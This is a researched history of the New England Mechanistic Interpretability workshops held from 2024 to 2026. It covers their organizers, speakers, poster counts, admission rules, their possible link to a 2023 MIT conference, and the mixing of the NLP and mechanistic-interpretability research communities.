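The first New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) met at Northeastern University on 19 August 2024, about three weeks after the one in Vienna. It was for academic and industry researchers living and working in New England, according to its home page, *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* (2024). Bau and Tegmark were the senior organizers. The student organizers were Koyena Pal of Northeastern, Kenneth Li of Harvard, Jannik Brinkmann of the University of Mannheim, and Eric Michaud of Tegmark's group.

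According to the NEMI (2024) program, Tegmark gave the welcome and moderated a panel on how MI can help keep AI safe and beneficial. Bau gave a closing talk and moderated a second panel, on the state of the field. Martin Wattenberg, Sarah Schwettmann and Sam Marks gave the keynotes. In the shorter talks, Brian Cheung presented the "Platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways as they improve. Li spoke about "instruction drift", in which a chatbot gradually stops following its original instructions during a long conversation. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman introduced NNsight, software for inspecting and altering a model's internal computations.

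The program lists 21 posters, 17 of them from New England universities, including nine from Harvard and three from MIT. Two of the MIT posters were by Josh Engels and David Baek, whom the Tegmark AI Safety Group lists as members. Engels's poster challenged the common assumption that language models represent all their features linearly.

### NEMI 2025 and 2026

The second workshop was also at Northeastern, on 22 August 2025. Bau and Pal stayed on as organizers, but Tegmark and Michaud did not. The other senior members of the committee, according to NEMI (2025), were Jacob Andreas of MIT, Hima Lakkaraju of Harvard and Najoung Kim of Boston University.

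Three of the four keynote speakers came from New England universities. The fourth, Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, an interpretability startup in San Francisco, spoke about where the field should go next. Tamar Rott Shaham of MIT asked whether language models can interpret humans, reversing the field's usual question. Mueller, by then at Boston University, discussed unsupervised methods, which look for structure in a network without starting from concepts that people have chosen. Ekdeep Singh Lubana of Harvard spoke on how researchers' unstated assumptions limit what their methods can find. The organizers also scheduled several rounds of "LLM Team Matching", apparently to help participants find collaborators.

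NEMI's *Accepted Work* (2025) lists 75 posters, more than three times as many as in 2024. Most were still about language models, but others covered image generators, protein models and a system that generates music.

The workshop moved to Boston University for its meeting on 14 August 2026. The organizing committee was entirely new, with five students from the university and four senior members, Mueller, Rott Shaham, Mark Crovella and Naomi Saphra (NEMI, 2026). Mueller and Rott Shaham had given keynotes the year before, and two of the students, Gabriel Franco and Divya Appapogu, had presented posters.

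The organizers received over 100 submissions, and nearly 300 people came, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). Some traveled from California, the UK and the Netherlands, so the audience was no longer purely regional. Speakers discussed the geometry of language models' representations, where AI systems "look" in complex images, and how to monitor a model's thinking automatically. People repeatedly discussed whether interpretability is a science. On one panel, professors discussed how interpretability could help the natural sciences and what its researchers could learn from them. Goodfire and the Enigma Project, a neuroscience and AI initiative at Stanford, sponsored the event.

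Boston University describes the 2026 turnout as significant growth, but no attendance figures for 2024 or 2025 seem to be public. The poster counts suggest that much of the growth came between the first two workshops. Those counts can't be compared directly with the number of submissions in 2026, because the organizers may not have accepted every submission.

### Did NEMI continue the 2023 conference?

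NEMI's organizers don't present it as a continuation of the MIT conference. They called the 2025 workshop "the 2nd" and the 2026 one "the 3rd", which makes 2024 the first. None of the three home pages mentions the MIT conference, even the 2024 page, where a reference would have been most natural. Organizers sometimes restart the count when they rename or move an event, so the numbering alone doesn't prove that NEMI began as a separate series. But no organizer seems to have published an account of how NEMI began, so there is no direct evidence that the count was restarted.

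Tegmark's involvement is the best evidence that the two meetings are connected. His group probably hosted the 2023 conference, and 15 months later he helped start another meeting on the same subject in the same area, with one of his students on the committee.

Tegmark's absence from the later committees is weak evidence about where NEMI came from. Nobody from the 2024 or 2025 committee was on the 2026 one, yet the 2026 workshop was plainly part of the same series. Tegmark was also still interested in the subject, and was giving talks on it in September 2026.

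The programs add little support. No known source places the same person at both the 2023 conference and a NEMI workshop. Omohundro, the only confirmed participant in 2023, isn't on NEMI's lists of speakers and poster presenters for 2024 or of keynote speakers and poster presenters for 2025. None of the published talk and poster titles from those two years mentions proof or formal verification, which were his subject. The safety panel that Tegmark moderated in 2024 is the closest match to what is known of the MIT program.

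Another difference is that the MIT organizers expected some people to travel, while NEMI started as a one-day workshop for people who already lived nearby. The New England NLP Meeting Series (NENLP) was a closer model for that format. The program for its spring 2024 meeting has the same mixture of short talks, a panel and posters in a single day as NEMI (NENLP, 2024). The names are also nearly the same, and some people took part in both. Nikhil Prakash of Northeastern spoke at NENLP and presented a poster at NEMI that August. Andreas was on NENLP's panel and joined NEMI's committee the following year. No source reports that NEMI's organizers copied NENLP, but the resemblance shows that they didn't need the MIT conference as a template.

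Saphra and Wiegreffe also list the MIT meeting, the ICML workshop and NEMI as separate events in their slides. NEMI is best described as a new series that a likely host of the 2023 conference helped to start. The ICML workshop is about as good a candidate for the conference's successor as NEMI, because Tegmark helped to organize it too and, like the MIT conference, it was meant for researchers from well beyond one region.

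### Getting in

The later workshops published much clearer rules than the MIT conference did:

| Meeting | To attend | To present |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, May 2023 | Fill out a form; "invite-only", according to Saphra and Wiegreffe | Propose a poster for the organizers to accept |
| ICML, July 2024 | Register for ICML's workshops | Submit a paper of up to 4 or 8 pages for double-blind review |
| NEMI, August 2024 | Register | Submit an abstract of up to 500 words |
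| NEMI, August 2025 | Register by 4 August | Submit work by 9 August and get a decision on 12 August |
| NEMI, August 2026 | Register, whatever your level of experience | Submit work on any aspect of interpretability |

In double-blind review, reviewers and authors don't know each other's names, so a newcomer's paper should have the same chance as a well-known researcher's. The ICML workshop was the most selective about papers but among the most open about attendance. Anyone who paid for a workshop registration and travelled to Vienna could attend.

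NEMI's requirements were much looser than the ICML workshop's. Under the 2024 call, the organizers would choose some submissions for talks and make the rest posters. Read literally, this meant that anyone who submitted something suitable could present. People could also bring unfinished or already published work. In 2025 the organizers allowed only three days between the submission deadline and their decisions, too little time for detailed reviews. NEMI was therefore a good place for a doctoral student to get early comments, but an accepted poster there was weaker evidence of quality than a paper at the ICML workshop.

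The ICML schedule may also help explain the conflicting descriptions of the MIT conference. It ends with an "Invite-only evening social" next to a link for applying. The organizers, who included Tegmark, evidently used "invite-only" for an event that anyone could ask to join. This makes it a little more plausible that the MIT organizers screened the people who filled out their form, though the evidence comes from a different event.

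### Whether the two communities mixed

The public programs of the ICML workshop and NEMI support Saphra and Wiegreffe's claim that NLP interpretability researchers often speak at MI meetings. Saphra was on the ICML panel, and Yonatan Belinkov, the BlackboxNLP founder, was on the second panel at NEMI 2024.

The ICML organizers, Nanda among them, also gave the older research more credit than Nanda had in his guide. Their website cites work on activation patching from 2020 onward. It lists Atticus Geiger, who led one of the two groups behind the earliest such work, as an organizer and panelist.

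NLP researchers then moved from speaking at NEMI to running it. Andreas joined the committee in 2025, and Saphra did so in 2026, two years after ending the history of the split with an appeal for the communities to connect. Many of the people who ran BlackboxNLP also took part in NEMI. The *Proceedings of the 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) had seven editors, five of whom had by then been speakers, poster presenters or organizers at NEMI. Kim and Mueller had also worked with Belinkov on the previous year's *Proceedings of the 7th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (Belinkov, Kim and colleagues, 2024) before they had any listed role at NEMI, so they came to it from the older community.

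Several posters at NEMI 2025 reflect this, dealing with translation, verb conjugation or syntax, although Saphra and Wiegreffe had described linguistics as a niche interest in MI a year earlier. The organizers also listed probes, an older tool from the NLP community, among the workshop's topics.

Most of this movement was by NLP researchers joining events that carried the MI label. There is much less evidence of MI researchers going to NLP meetings. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the ICML workshop as an example of the MI community's preference for creating its own venues when BlackboxNLP already existed. The 2025 BlackboxNLP proceedings include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into more readable parts and which Anthropic's researchers had made popular in MI. The benchmark is not strong evidence that MI researchers were joining NLP meetings, because NLP researchers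 had long been interested in sparse representations and could have adopted the method themselves.

Some of the contact between the communities began before NEMI. In March 2024, five months before the first workshop, Marks, Michaud, Belinkov, Bau and Mueller posted a paper on circuits with one other researcher. All five later had a role at NEMI, so for them the workshop was a place to meet existing collaborators. The lists of speakers and organizers don't show how many of the nearly 300 people at the 2026 meeting came from each community.
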